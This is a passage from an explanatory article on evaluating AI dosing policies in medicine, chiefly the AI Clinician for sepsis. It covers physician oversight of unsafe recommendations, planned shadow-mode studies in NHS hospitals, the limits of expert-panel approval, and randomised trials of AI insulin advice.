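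The miss rate could be higher in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice. The physicians also had no other patients to care for and no time pressure. A third of the advice was unsafe, which may have kept them alert, whereas doctors who see mostly sensible advice for months may check it less carefully. But failing to stop an automatic dose isn't the same as prescribing it, and on a real ward a nurse or another doctor might notice the error.

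Advice can also influence doctors who reject it. After seeing unsafe advice, physicians changed their own vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The larger change is as wide as the entire range covered by Sun and Tang's lowest dose level. In at least one scenario, most of this influence was on physicians who asked for another opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of the changes. But a hospital that counts only how often doctors overrule a system would miss these changes.

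Colleagues do not always help physicians reject unsafe recommendations. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had planned to stop the unsafe dose then agreed to let it go ahead.

Explanations did not clearly help either. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 of the physicians. The screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation, including the patient's predicted risk of death and the measurements that had influenced the advice most. Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations. Physicians gave the explanations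 an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

These results support using a doctor's review as a second check against gross errors, but not relying on it to make an unsafe policy acceptable, especially if the policy's errors are less obvious than the ones in the simulation.

### The AI Clinician on current patients

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's own dose suggestions for 24 patient scenarios in a 2023 experiment. This was closer to practice on a working ward than simulations with invented advice, which cannot show what a particular policy will recommend there, but the patients still came from old American records.

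Imperial College London therefore planned two studies in British hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a shadow-mode study in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The researchers would compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions, and later show recommendations to clinicians to find out whether they found the tool acceptable. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the second study's registration, the XP1 team showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care clinicians. This let the team test the connection to electronic records and check the system's safety without affecting anyone's care.

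XP2 was meant to go further, by running the AI Clinician in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. Senior doctors would answer these questions each time they evaluated a recommendation:

- Does the suggested dose appear appropriate, too high or too low?
- Will you change your prescription because of it?
- Would you intervene if the dose were about to be given automatically?

XP2 would not be purely a shadow-mode study, because a doctor could change a prescription in response. Its main outcomes were practical, such as how often the system failed to respond, how long it took and whether the data it needed were available. The plan excluded patients who were not to receive vasopressors or whom doctors expected to die within 24 hours, which would avoid many of the end-of-life cases that distort retrospective studies. The target of 64 participants was too small to show whether the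 system saved lives.

Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study. One copy of the *AI Clinician XP2* registration, last updated in February 2023, gives June 2023 as the planned completion date and lists the study's status as unknown. The copy on ClinicalTrials.Veeva still lists the study as not yet enrolling.

Even a successful shadow-mode study would not show how the system affects survival, because patients would still receive their doctors' treatment. But researchers could ask doctors why they disagreed with a recommended dose. If doctors often cite information the system never received, such as a swollen leg, a family's wishes or an ultrasound result, the researchers will have found a source of confounding that they could not have found by analyzing the original data.

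### What approval means when experts disagree

The vignette study shows how much experts can differ. Unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient. The five panel members discussed any treatment whose scores differed by more than three points, as they did for 28 of 88 treatments. The rest received the median of the members' scores, which could hide disagreement. One expert could score a treatment 3, on the harmful side of the scale, and another 6 without triggering a discussion.

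If 60% of all experts prefer a vasopressor for some patient and 40% prefer more fluid, a random panel of five will have a majority for the vasopressor 68% of the time, and two such panels will agree only 57% of the time. Whether the policy's advice counts as correct would then depend heavily on which experts were on the panel. Discussion can produce a consensus within one panel, but another panel might reach a different one.

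Experts agree much more about extreme doses. Nagendran and colleagues report that in a pilot for the simulation study, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels. Expert review is therefore better suited to finding dangerous recommendations than to ranking reasonable ones. If all five experts think a dose would harm the patient, researchers have a good reason to block it, or at least to demand strong evidence for it.

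Experts' approval cannot show that a policy improves on expert care, because their opinion is the standard. If a policy recommended a better treatment than any of the panel would choose, the panel would rate it lower. Festor and colleagues describe a related dilemma, in which doctors must filter out harmful advice without also rejecting advice that is unusual but better than their own. In real use, the 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped could include some of this better advice, and neither doctors nor researchers could identify it without evidence from patients' outcomes.

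A fairer rating study would mix the policy's recommendations with the treatments that real doctors gave and hide which were which. This would reduce bias for or against a computer's advice, though the ratings would still be opinions. Researchers could then report how many experts considered each treatment harmful, as well as the average score.

### Randomised trials

Only patient outcomes can show whether the experts or the policy were right, and a randomised trial is the strongest way to compare them. Sivaraman and colleagues randomised physicians and measured their decisions about written cases, not patient outcomes. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes learned fluid policies as a source of hypotheses that need prospective testing before they guide care. Imperial planned a large randomised trial of the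 AI Clinician after XP2, but there is no sign that it has begun.

Diabetes research has gone further by using a learned policy to treat patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) presents an insulin policy that did better than junior and intermediate-level physicians in a blinded review. The developers then used the policy to treat 16 hospital patients, whose average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L without any episodes of severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves when patients receive closely supervised insulin in hospital, so the trial can't show how much of the fall was due to the policy.

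*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) reports a randomised trial that compared an AI system for insulin advice with senior physicians in 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time within the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the physicians' group. The difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0) met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), the review that gives these figures, describes the system as driven by machine learning but does not identify it as reinforcement learning. The trial shows that researchers can test AI dosing advice rigorously, but it may not have tested a learned policy in the sense used here.

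Insulin is also an easier case than sepsis. Glucose responds within hours, sensors can measure it continuously, and doctors broadly agree on the target range. In sepsis, the outcome that matters is survival, and a trial needs many more patients to detect a difference. If 22.5% of patients die under usual care, as in the AI Clinician's original data, a trial would need about 2,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 19.5%.

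Such a trial would compare doctors who receive the advice with doctors who do not, so its result would depend on how doctors use the advice as well as on the policy. Researchers would need to record each recommendation, the doctor's first plan and the treatment given. If experts also rated the recommendations before anyone knew the outcomes, the trial could provide some evidence on whether expert approval predicts benefit to patients. No published trial of a learned sepsis policy appears to have done this.
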